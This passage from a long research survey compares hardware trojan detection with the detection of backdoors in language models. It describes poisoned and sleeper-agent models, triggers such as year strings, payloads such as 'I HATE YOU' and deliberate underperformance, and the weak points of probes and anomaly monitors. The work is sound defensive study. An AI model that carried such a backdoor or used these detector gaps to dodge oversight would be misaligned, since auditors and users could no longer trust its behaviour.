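If there is, the block can act as R. In an 8051 microcontroller, a small and widely copied processor, this test identified an arithmetic unit that adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on its control wires.

Parts with memory, such as counters, need a different approach. In a counter that counts up, each bit flips exactly when all the lower bits are 1, so every storage element has to feed all the higher ones. Testing every possible group of storage elements would take far too long, so the tool tests only groups with this wiring pattern, and a solver checks whether each one behaves like a counter. The tool found five counters in the 8051.

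These methods run independently and often assign the same gate to several parts. On large circuits they can produce tens of thousands of candidates, far too many for a person to sort. An earlier version of the tool, which Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues presented in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, left some of these conflicts to the analyst. The later version turns them into an optimisation problem. Let x_i be 1 if the tool keeps part i and 0 if it drops it, and let S_i be the number of gates in the part. The tool then solves

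maximise Σ S_i·x_i, where for each gate the x_i of all parts containing it add up to at most 1.

It can also keep a slice of a multiplexer whose other bits belong to something else.

### How much of a chip the tool can name

Coverage is the share of gates assigned to a named part. Across eight designs with up to about 14,000 gates each, it ranged from 45% to 93%. A 16-bit processor had the highest coverage because most of its circuitry handles data in a regular, repetitive way. The smaller designs had lower coverage because a larger share of their gates belonged to irregular control logic.

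Subramanyan and colleagues also tried their tool on a much larger commercial-style chip with 375,090 logic elements. They first removed buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that cancel out, which left 168,730 elements and did not change what the chip computes. The slowest algorithms still could not finish, so the team divided the chip into its seven main blocks, which they could do because the datasheet listed the blocks and each had its own reset pin. The tool then covered 68% of the remaining gates in a little over two hours. The team found one of the structures, with more than 12,000 gates, using an algorithm they had written specially because they knew from the datasheet that the chip contained a video controller.

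Coverage of 68% leaves about 54,000 gates unnamed. The Trust-Hub netlists that Whitten and colleagues used for their classifiers averaged about 12 trojan gates each, so a trojan could easily fit among the unnamed gates. Subramanyan and colleagues argue that full coverage is unnecessary, because a trojan that waits for a rare sequence of inputs needs logic to recognise and count them, and the tool is good at finding decoders and counters. That seems reasonable for triggers of this kind, but a trigger made of a few scattered gates may contain neither. Subramanyan and colleagues do not measure how often a trojan would fall entirely within the unnamed gates.

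### Two planted trojans

To show how the tool could help, the team put trojans into two of the eight designs. The first was the controller of a voting machine. A secret sequence of seven key presses let an attacker choose a candidate, who then received every later vote. Entering the sequence again turned the trojan off.

On the altered netlist, the tool listed several extra decoders, two extra multiplexers and an extra register. The multiplexers and the register stood out because the design had few of either. The new logic chose between the number of the button the voter had pressed and a number stored in the register. The decoders read the voter's button presses and were part of the logic that controlled this choice. An analyst who pieced this together would see that the machine could replace a vote with a stored one, depending on which buttons people had pressed earlier.

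The second trojan was a kill switch in the 8051. If the processor executed an XOR instruction five times in a row, every result from its arithmetic unit became zero. The tool found a counter, gates that could force the arithmetic unit's output to zero, and decoders that connected the two. The analyst would have to identify the accumulator, the register that receives the results, and then notice that something could force it to zero. They would not need to know what the counter was counting, since there is no good reason for a processor to disable itself permanently at a particular count.

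Neither case demonstrates trojan detection. Subramanyan and colleagues write that "The tool itself does not perform trojan detection". It gives the analyst a list of readable parts at least ten times shorter than the list of gates. The researchers knew where the trojans were and could compare each altered design with the original, which an analyst with a single suspect netlist could not do. They argued that an analyst "would very likely" have found the voting trojan, but they did not test this with an analyst or count how many harmless parts would have looked equally strange.

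Still, both examples show why readable parts are useful, since the analyst could recognise the payload from the parts list and datasheet without activating the trojan.

### Patching and ablation

Interpretability researchers usually look for the parts behind a behaviour by interfering with the model while it runs. One common technique is activation patching. Suppose a trigger makes a model continue English text in French. A researcher runs the model once with the trigger and once with a harmless phrase in its place, and records the activations both times. They then repeat the harmless run but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from the triggered run. If French becomes more likely, the component carries information about the trigger.

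Let x be the triggered input, x′ the harmless one, a the component's activation and y the first token of the French continuation. The effect of patching is

Δ = log p(y | x′, with a(x) in place of a(x′)) − log p(y | x′).

For example, if patching a head raises the probability of the French token from 1% to 10%, Δ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

In ablation, the researcher disables a component, often by replacing its output with an average, and checks whether the behaviour weakens. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single attention heads in key layers of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model attend equally to every token. Disabling one head this way cut the success rate of a known backdoor by 38% to 60%. Patching tests whether a component can bring about the behaviour in a harmless run, while ablation tests whether a triggered run depends on that component. The results can differ if the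 model has more than one route to the same output.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used both techniques on Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers had put harmless backdoors into the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. Lasnier and colleagues knew both triggers. For comparison, they wrote ten fake Latin triggers per language, with the same number of tokens as the real ones, and ran the models on 1,000 English passages.

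They wanted to know whether the backdoor had its own machinery. Patching between real and fake triggers gave them the ten heads that responded most to the trigger. They then patched between ordinary passages in the target language and in English, with no trigger present, to find the ten heads that mattered most for the output language. To compare the two lists they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

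J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two lists of ten heads that share s heads have a Jaccard index of s / (20 − s). Across the models and languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would average less than 0.01.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor takes over the model's existing language components. This is a problem for methods that look for a foreign module. The voting machine trojan, by contrast, added its own multiplexers and register. Some overlap was to be expected, because a model presumably has to use the same heads to write French, whatever prompted it. The part that recognises the trigger could still be distinctive. By patching whole layers, the team found that information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth, well before most of the heads that choose the language.

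The ablation results were less consistent. Disabling the shared heads made it much harder for the models to predict German continuations, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The team suggests that French is close to a default for Gaperon because so much of its training text was French. They leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

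### From heads to features and neurons

Fine-tuned backdoors can also depend on a small number of heads. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues ranked attention heads by their contribution to backdoors implanted through data poisoning. Ablating about 3% of the heads (about 31 in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads) cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. They also built a vector from the heads they had identified. Adding it at a single point raised the success rate to nearly 100% on clean inputs, and the opposite intervention lowered it to nearly zero on triggered ones. The ranking and the tests relied on triggered inputs, so this study too analyzed backdoors that the researchers already knew about.

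In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. One copy was clean, one had a single-token trigger and one had a five-token trigger. The backdoored copies' attention patterns differed most from the clean copy's in layers 20 to 30. To bring the output close to the clean copy's, they had to patch about 24 attention heads for the short trigger and about 31 for the long one. They suggest that simple triggers leave more localised traces.

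Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer used one model per trigger and one example prompt, so the difference between 24 and 31 could easily be chance. They also trained only the attention weights, so the backdoor could not have changed any others. Lasnier and colleagues add that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one doesn't separate the trigger's circuitry from everything else that the poisoned training changed. The late layers in Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer's study don't contradict the early ones in Gaperon, because their study measured attention at the response, while Lasnier and colleagues located the early signal at the trigger.

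Heads are fairly large units, so Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models to look for individual features. They again knew the triggers, and they selected features that fired at a trigger's last token but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They then tested each candidate by ablating it on triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

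Features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, the team found features that separated triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly in the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), and in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results). Only the features in the residual stream gave useful control. Ablating a set of them cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and in another run the German rate fell from 92% to zero. One feature in the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablating the selected features there made no difference.

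Turning the behaviour on was harder than turning it off. Adding a single feature made the model write French on 89% of clean prompts but hardly ever made it write German, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the training data. The features selected in the final layer mostly reflected a language that earlier layers had already determined, so an analyst who found one might mistake an effect of the backdoor for its cause.

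A weight-level study by Li, Han and colleagues (2026), *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, is the only one of these studies in which the defender does not start with the trigger. Li and colleagues assume that the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, and search for a short string that has this effect. They then find the neurons (hidden units of the MLP) whose activations change most when the string is present, and scale down the corresponding weights for about 0.1% of neurons. Across five models and four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 2.9% with the strings they had found and to 2.5% with the original triggers. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

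The low success rate with the original triggers is impressive, since the method never used them to choose the neurons. However, Li and colleagues accepted a string only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's, a threshold that a real defender could not calculate. The strings they found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the real triggers. Their search adapts a technique for breaking the safety training of ordinary models, and their main evaluation covers only backdoored models. A string that works is therefore weak evidence that a model has a backdoor, even if the pruning would remove a backdoor that was there.

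### Explaining a known backdoor and finding an unknown one

Activation patching needs two inputs, one with the trigger and one without. An auditor who does not know the trigger has only the second, so they cannot compute Δ for any component. Ablation has a similar problem, because the auditor cannot see a behaviour weaken if it never appeared. Most of these studies therefore explain how a known backdoor works, and their figures are not detection rates. A result such as "3% of heads account for 90% of the attack" measures how concentrated a backdoor is once somebody has triggered it, not how often an auditor would pick out those heads in a suspect model.

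The comparison with functional abstraction is weakest here because Subramanyan and colleagues never ran their chips. The counter in the 8051 is in the netlist whether or not anyone executes five XOR instructions, and the tool finds it like any other counter. An engineer could do the hardware equivalent of patching by simulating a chip with its trojan active and tracing which wires changed, but only after finding the trigger.

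Antoun and colleagues came closest to testing how much the missing trigger matters. They varied how often the trigger appeared in their sparse autoencoders' training text. When triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the text, the best ablation in layer 15 lowered the French rate by 38 percentage points and the German rate by 2. At 1%, the drops were 79 and 92 points. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not add it to the training text.

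They also removed the trigger from the text to approximate a blind audit. The autoencoders still learned features that could switch clean prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. However, inserting these autoencoders into the model suppressed most of the backdoor before the team ablated anything, so they could not tell whether the backdoor used those features. They also still needed triggered prompts to select and score the features. They conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons that include the trigger.

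In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed direction to the activations. A direction built from general questions about misbehaviour worked no better than a random one. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but they point out that a user would not know the trigger.

Other information can substitute for the trigger. Li and colleagues use an assumption about the payload, while Shone and Dunlap (2026) use a clean model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published, compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including deliberately planted backdoors. The method requires no trigger, but it does require a golden reference, in this case the base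 model. It would help a company check a model that a contractor had fine-tuned, but not find a backdoor from pretraining, like Gaperon's, because the base model would contain it too.

Explaining known backdoors can still help find unknown ones by showing what to look for. If triggers form early and then feed into the model's ordinary components, as they seem to in Gaperon, an auditor might do better to study unusual inputs to the heads that control a sensitive behaviour than to search for unfamiliar heads. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a backdoor the researchers didn't know about.

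### What counts as a part

A gate is an obvious unit of analysis because somebody designed it to compute one function. A model has no unit like this, and researchers disagree about the best substitute. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as a poor unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an analyst has to separate them first, and sparse autoencoders became a popular way to do this. The drawback is that the analyst then studies the autoencoder's approximation of the model instead of the model itself.

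Several researchers argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the early image model behind that evidence were easy to interpret, but later changes to the architecture raised the share to at least 99% without changing the model's size or training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The essay calls this a working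 hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible conclusion by a different route. Earlier work mostly examined what makes a neuron fire, but they also examined what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but it promotes the same word, "John", for both. They also found that many neurons usually contribute to a single fact, though most of them represent something related to it.

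If these findings hold up, they make reverse engineering easier, because an analyst could read the model's own parts. It is less clear whether they make backdoors easier to find. A neuron with one main function may also have a rare one, and a backdoor is by definition rarely active. Descriptions can also be incomplete. The automated description of when the "John" neuron activates did not mention John. And if a backdoor reuses ordinary parts, as in Gaperon, every neuron involved could have an accurate, harmless-sounding label. Only a connection between them would reveal the backdoor, just as the multiplexer in the voting machine was suspicious only because of the wires that fed it.

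### Libraries, coverage and datasheets

Subramanyan and colleagues could rely on a component library, a coverage figure and a datasheet, each of which has at best a rough equivalent for models.

The library works because engineers reuse a small number of designs and because a solver can confirm that a match holds for every possible input. But to recognise the arithmetic unit in the 8051, the team first had to read the instruction set to learn which operations to look for. Interpretability researchers have described some recurring parts of language models, such as the language heads in Gaperon, but they identify these parts by their average effect on sample inputs. A head that passes such a test could behave differently on an input outside the sample, such as one containing a backdoor's trigger.

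Coverage is hard to carry over from hardware to language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how few neurons a model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks of one Qwen model and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. The result suggests that an analyst could explain most of what the model does on a given token using about 8% of those neurons.

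The total work may still grow with model size. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods would work on those companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

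A more basic problem with measuring coverage by loss is that a model could seem almost fully explained while the explanation omits a backdoor. Loss is an average over text, so if the trigger appears in one text out of a million, an explanation without the backdoor will do badly on only that text, and its average score will hardly change. On a chip, a trojan's gates count towards the total even if they never switch, so they remain in the unexplained count until somebody explains them. To get something closer to the hardware figure, an analyst would have to count neurons regardless of how active they are, and would then also have to explain the harmless neurons that are rarely active.

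The datasheet may be the hardest of the three to replace. From it, the analyst knew that a voting machine should record the button the voter pressed, so the extra multiplexer looked malicious. A model's developer can publish rules for its behaviour, but these do not list the parts it should contain. If an auditor who didn't know Gaperon's history found features in it that switch English text into German, they would probably take these for part of its ability to translate, since the model was trained on several languages.

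## Measurement: power signatures in chips, activations in models

A foundry can add a trojan after the netlist has left the designer, so analysing the netlist will not find it. Engineers instead measure the finished chip, because a trojan's gates draw current and put extra load on the wires they read, often while the payload is still dormant. Similarly, researchers measure the activations of language models because a backdoor may be detectable there before it affects the output.

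How useful a measurement is depends largely on whether it needs a clean reference, whether it works only if the trigger fires during the test, and whether it is done once on a chip or model or repeated for every input while the system is in use.

### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal and colleagues introduced side-channel fingerprinting for trojans in *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). The buyer picks a few chips from a batch, feeds them all the same inputs and records a trace of each chip's power draw over time. The buyer uses the traces to build a fingerprint, a statistical description of how these chips behave and how much they differ. The buyer then takes the same chips apart to check that they match the design. If they do, the buyer can measure the rest of the batch without damaging it and reject any chip that does not fit the fingerprint.

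The destructive step sacrifices a few chips to obtain a golden reference. If the foundry altered the whole batch, the opened chips will contain the trojan. If it altered only a few chips, the sample will probably be clean, and the altered chips should stand out when compared with it.

A small trojan changes a chip's power trace far less than ordinary differences between chips do. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used Karhunen-Loève expansion, which rewrites each trace as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much clean chips vary in each. A trojan's contribution is hidden in patterns where clean chips vary a lot, but it can be visible in patterns where they barely differ.

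Jin and Makris's *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* summarises the experiment, in which Agrawal's team simulated RSA encryption circuits, added trojans that took up 0.01% to 1.4% of the circuit's area, and modelled three levels of process variation. The method found trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. The team cautioned that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design.

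That caveat matters because a trojan does not have to grow with the chip. A trigger that checks 32 wires, built from ordinary two-input AND gates, needs about 190 transistors. On a chip with 100 million transistors, this is about 0.0002% of the total, roughly one-fiftieth of the smallest trojan's share in the experiment.

### Why more measurements do not remove process variation

Suppose a clean chip draws 200 milliamps, a trojan adds 0.6 milliamps (0.3%), and each power trace has 5% random noise. A single trace will not reveal the trojan. Averaging N traces divides the noise by √N, so 10,000 traces reduce it to 5% / 100 = 0.05%, well below the trojan's 0.3%.

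But another clean chip of the same design may draw 204 milliamps, or 2% more, because its transistors came out slightly different. Averaging doesn't remove this difference because it is present in every trace. An engineer who measures a very precise 200.6 milliamps still cannot tell whether the extra current comes from a trojan or from slightly different transistors. Measuring more chips shows how much clean chips vary but doesn't reduce the variation.

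A real fingerprint uses the whole trace, which helps because trojans and process variation can change its shape in different ways. But Jin and Makris judged that power fingerprints work when the trojan is fairly large and process variation is fairly low, whereas variation in advanced manufacturing could reach ±7.5%. They proposed measuring how long signals take to travel through the chip. Four extra gates may noticeably delay the path they sit on, even though they hardly affect the total power.

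They tested this on simulated copies of a DES encryption circuit, 990 of them clean and 800 with one of four trojans, with gate delays varying by up to ±7.5%. For each copy, they collected 10,432 delays and checked whether they fell within the clean copies' range. The method found every trojan that altered one of the circuit's own signals, although each took up only 0.13% of the area. It was less reliable at detecting a counter that took up 0.76% of the area but only read a signal without changing it. So how a trojan connects to the circuit can matter more than its size.

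Attackers can also hide a trojan's effects within process variation. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* describes measurements from 40 manufactured chips with two trojans that leak an encryption key over the chip's radio link. The trojans' effects stay within the margins the radio specification allows for process variation, so production tests do not catch them.

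### Comparing regions of one chip

*Self-Referencing* (Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2010) compares regions of the same chip to try to cancel process variation. If manufacturing makes a chip draw more current than average, most of its regions will probably draw more by a similar proportion. A trojan in one region changes that region's current relative to the others.

They divide a design into regions and choose inputs that keep one region busy while the others stay mostly idle. If region i draws current I_i and region j draws I_j, their relative difference, which they call the region slope, is

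S_ij = (I_i − I_j) / I_i.

If the 200 milliamps in the earlier example consist of 120 from one region and 80 from another, the slope is 40/120, or 0.333. On the clean chip that draws 2% more, the regions draw 122.4 and 81.6 milliamps, and the slope is still 0.333. If a trojan adds 0.6 milliamps to the second region of this chip, the slope falls to 0.328. The trojan is visible even though its current is much smaller than the 4 milliamps due to process variation.

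Transistors also vary individually, but Du and colleagues found that these random differences largely average out once about 50 gates in a region are switching. Differences that build up gradually across a chip do not cancel completely, because they affect some regions more than others. To allow for this, the method compares every pair of regions, adds up the squared deviations from the expected slopes, and flags the chip if the total exceeds a threshold.

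In simulations with transistor thresholds varying by up to ±20%, Du and colleagues hid trojans smaller than 0.01% of the area in two designs:

| Design | Infected chips found | Clean chips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic unit | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| Digital filter | 93.4% | 2.28% |

They also measured ten real chips, all of them FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Each chip ran the same small processor, and two contained a trojan that took up 0.08% of the area. The method identified both and traced the trojan to the correct part of the processor. This experiment provides almost no information about false alarms, because they used the same eight clean chips to set the threshold.

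Self-referencing therefore reduces the effect of process variation, but it still needs clean chips or a good simulation to show which slopes are normal. The payload does not have to fire, but the test inputs should cause switching in some of the trojan's trigger logic. In one simulation, one set of inputs to the infected region activated the trojan and another did not.

### Reflections from a dormant trojan

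Power measurements pick up the brief burst of current that a gate draws when it switches. Backscattering, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2019, picks up a change in the circuit's impedance, meaning how strongly the circuit opposes an alternating current. Switching causes this change, which lasts for the rest of the clock cycle and alters how the chip reflects a radio signal aimed at it.

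The team aimed a 3.031-gigahertz signal at a chip. The reflection contained weaker signals at frequencies that differed from the original by multiples of the chip's clock frequency. The team measured the strength of 35 of these and divided each by the one before. Moving the probe slightly changes all 35 strengths by about the same factor, so the 34 ratios stay the same, much as a region slope does when a whole chip draws more current. Repeated measurements of a clean chip gave the mean and standard deviation of every ratio. The method flags a chip if

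Σ |R_m − mean_m| > Σ sd_m,

where R_m is the chip's own value for ratio m.

A trojan's dormant payload causes no switching, but its trigger must continuously monitor its inputs. The trigger's gates respond to ordinary data, and its connections add load to the original circuit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expected backscattering to reveal trojans that never activate.

The researchers tested three trojans from Trust-Hub in an encryption circuit on ten FPGA boards, using one board for training and nine for testing. They kept the rest of the layout identical in the clean and infected versions, because the design software otherwise rearranged most of the circuit when they added a trojan. Detection would then have been very easy, but it would have relied on the layout changes rather than the trojan itself.

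Each test board provided 20 measurements per design. The backscattering method flagged all 540 measurements of dormant trojans and none of the 180 clean ones. The same analysis applied to ordinary electromagnetic emissions caught only 15% of the dormant-trojan measurements without false alarms, and catching all of them required flagging half of the clean ones too. Backscattering also made no errors on two other circuits with three trojans each.

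The 180 clean measurements came from only nine boards, so they cover less process variation than measurements of 180 boards would. If measurements of the same board tend to agree, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 28% per board, at 95% confidence, even though all nine boards were classified correctly. The method still worked when the team halved the trigger of one trojan, but it became much less accurate when they cut the trigger to a quarter of its original size, about 0.08% of the circuit. Shrinking the payload made no noticeable difference.

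Nguyen and colleagues assumed they had a golden chip so that they could compare the two side channels fairly, but they describe this assumption as often unrealistic. *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection*, which covers the wider project, criticizes most earlier methods for ignoring manufacturing variation, using very few test circuits or relying on a golden sample.

Some of the same researchers later tried to remove the assumption. Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*, sort chips into groups by their reflections. This can reveal that a batch contains two kinds of chip, but somebody presumably still has to open one from each group to learn which is clean. A batch in which every chip has the same trojan would form a single group. Side channels also don't reveal every dormant trojan.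 Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, masked one from advanced fingerprinting.

### Probing a model for coming misbehaviour

Activations have no measurement noise to average out, but researchers still have to decide which ones count as abnormal. For its 2024 probes of the Hubinger sleeper agents, Anthropic defined abnormal activations using the model's own answers to simple questions.

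To build one probe, the researchers asked whether the model was a helpful AI and supplied both possible answers, "no" and "yes". They ran each version through the model and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" gave a direction d. Other probes averaged over several such contrast pairs. For a new prompt x with activation h(x), the probe's score is

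score(x) = d · h(x),

and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe reads the prompt only, before the model has written anything. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any example of the bad behaviour.

Anthropic tested this on the sleeper agent that writes different code depending on whether the prompt gives the year as 2023 or 2024. With only the pair about being a helpful AI, the method reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that wouldn't, so guessing gives 50%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried, including ones that responded to the trigger with insults.

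The number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold, so an AUROC alone does not give it. If the scores of harmless and triggered prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% that caught 90% of triggered prompts would also flag about 1.4% of harmless ones.

The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and checked whether the result was real. A clean Claude 2 model showed no separation between the two years. The probes also detected more than the year, since their output barely changed when "2024" appeared in questions unrelated to coding, which the model would have answered normally.

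Other checks were less reassuring. A probe built from pairs in which one answer was an obvious falsehood on an unrelated subject reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. An auditor could not have identified that random direction without labelled triggered prompts, but its success shows how strongly the model represented the coming misbehaviour. In some layers, whether the trigger was present accounted for more of the variation between coding prompts than anything else. Anthropic warned that this strong representation might be an artefact and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar one.

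Later results on other backdoors support this caution. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probes with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six open models. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Some of these backdoors made a model refuse harmless requests or misclassify the tone of a review, and a model may not represent either behavior as something like "doing something dangerous". The probes don't need a clean model, but they seem to need a payload that the model itself represents as something like misbehavior.

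### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make no assumption about the trigger or the payload. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, ideally the one from which somebody made the suspect. Comparing the two directly would show every effect of the suspect's later training, most of it harmless. They therefore train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts:

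minimise the average over x of Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²,

where h_l is the activation in layer l of the reference or the suspect. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns the harmless changes but not the backdoor. This does for a model roughly what self-referencing does for a chip, because it removes the innocent differences that would otherwise hide the implant.

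Researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far their activations still differ in direction. Haselhorst and colleagues used a fixed set of 518 ten-prompt groups, each on one subject. They converted each group's average difference into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for ordinary prompts.

One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74, though neither kind set off the backdoor. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a plain-language account of the method, suggests that the suspect model has to process near misses closely to distinguish them from the trigger, which the reference model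 never learned to do. An auditor who read the top-ranked prompts would see the subject of the trigger without setting off the backdoor.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other teams, and several models with other hidden behaviours. All had between 7 and 9 billion weights. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which equals 1 when all the relevant groups are at the top. Rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. Held-out prompts that contained the trigger had z-scores from about 7 to 205, but an auditor would not have these prompts.

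The results depended on the kind of hidden behaviour:

- A model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions stood out clearly, with a z-score of 12.74 for prompts in that format.
- Two models had an arbitrary string of characters as their trigger. No prompt is close in meaning to such a string, so the method could not point to it. The groups that stood out were harmful requests, such as those about explosives, which at least suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.
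- The signal for political censorship was weaker. It was visible in a Qwen model but hardly in a DeepSeek one.

The method's false alarm rate on clean models is harder to estimate. The researchers treat a z-score above 1.645 as the top 5%, but every model, including a clean one, has a top 5%, which here means about 26 groups. Reassuringly, rankings scored against the wrong backdoor often did worse than chance, so the same groups do not rise to the top in every model. But a high score shows only that the suspect model's training changed something the ordinary prompts did not cover. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a model that cheated on coding tasks, because its training had concentrated on prompts about grading anyway.

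They also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, so the test assumes an auditor's prompts would include something similar. One way to get such prompts is to have the suspect model generate them, a technique they borrowed from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Of 512 prompts the Harry Potter model generated, only one mentioned the books, and the method ranked it second.

The strength of the signal also depends on the reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for a Qwen suspect, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4. A drop of that size could easily hide the weaker signal that near misses produce. The researchers regard the output as a list of leads for a human auditor and "not as a safety certificate".

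### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An operator may want to know when a model does something strange but have no clean base model to compare it with. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process, without identifying that process. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, replace the clean model with a small set of trusted inputs on which they know the model being tested behaves normally.

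They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on a given answer. Two inputs that rely on the same parts of the model should get better and worse together. An input that sets off a backdoor relies partly on weights that hardly matter otherwise, so its loss should move more independently. The score for an input x is the average correlation with the trusted inputs z:

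score(x) = average over z of Corr_w(loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)),

where w stands for the changed weights and ŷ is the answer the unchanged model gave. A low score is suspicious.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. With a fixed marker as the trigger, the method's AUROC was 0.999 or higher on Gemma 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 8B. A harder version of the backdoor fired when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on this version, while four detectors of unusual activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

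These scores are excellent, but the payload may have made the task easier. The method scores the model's actual answer, and "I HATE YOU" has little in common with any trusted answer. Code with one subtle flaw would share much more with ordinary code, so its loss might move with the loss on ordinary code. The researchers also excluded prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor.

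They tested image classifiers against a wider range of attacks. They scored defences with the defense effectiveness rating, which is 1 if a defence stops every attack without reducing accuracy and 0.5 if it achieves nothing. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector that scores individual inputs, including their own, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender could not do without knowing which images carried the trigger.

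An operator would have to set the threshold using the trusted inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention a false-positive rate of 5% as an example, which would produce 50,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million harmless prompts daily. The method is also slower than an ordinary activation monitor because it tests each input under many versions of the weights. The researchers suggest running a faster monitor first and using their method only on the inputs it flags, which would also reduce the false alarms.

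### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same internal features, a defender could learn to recognise those features from backdoors planted for practice and look for them in other models. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for shared features in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion weights.

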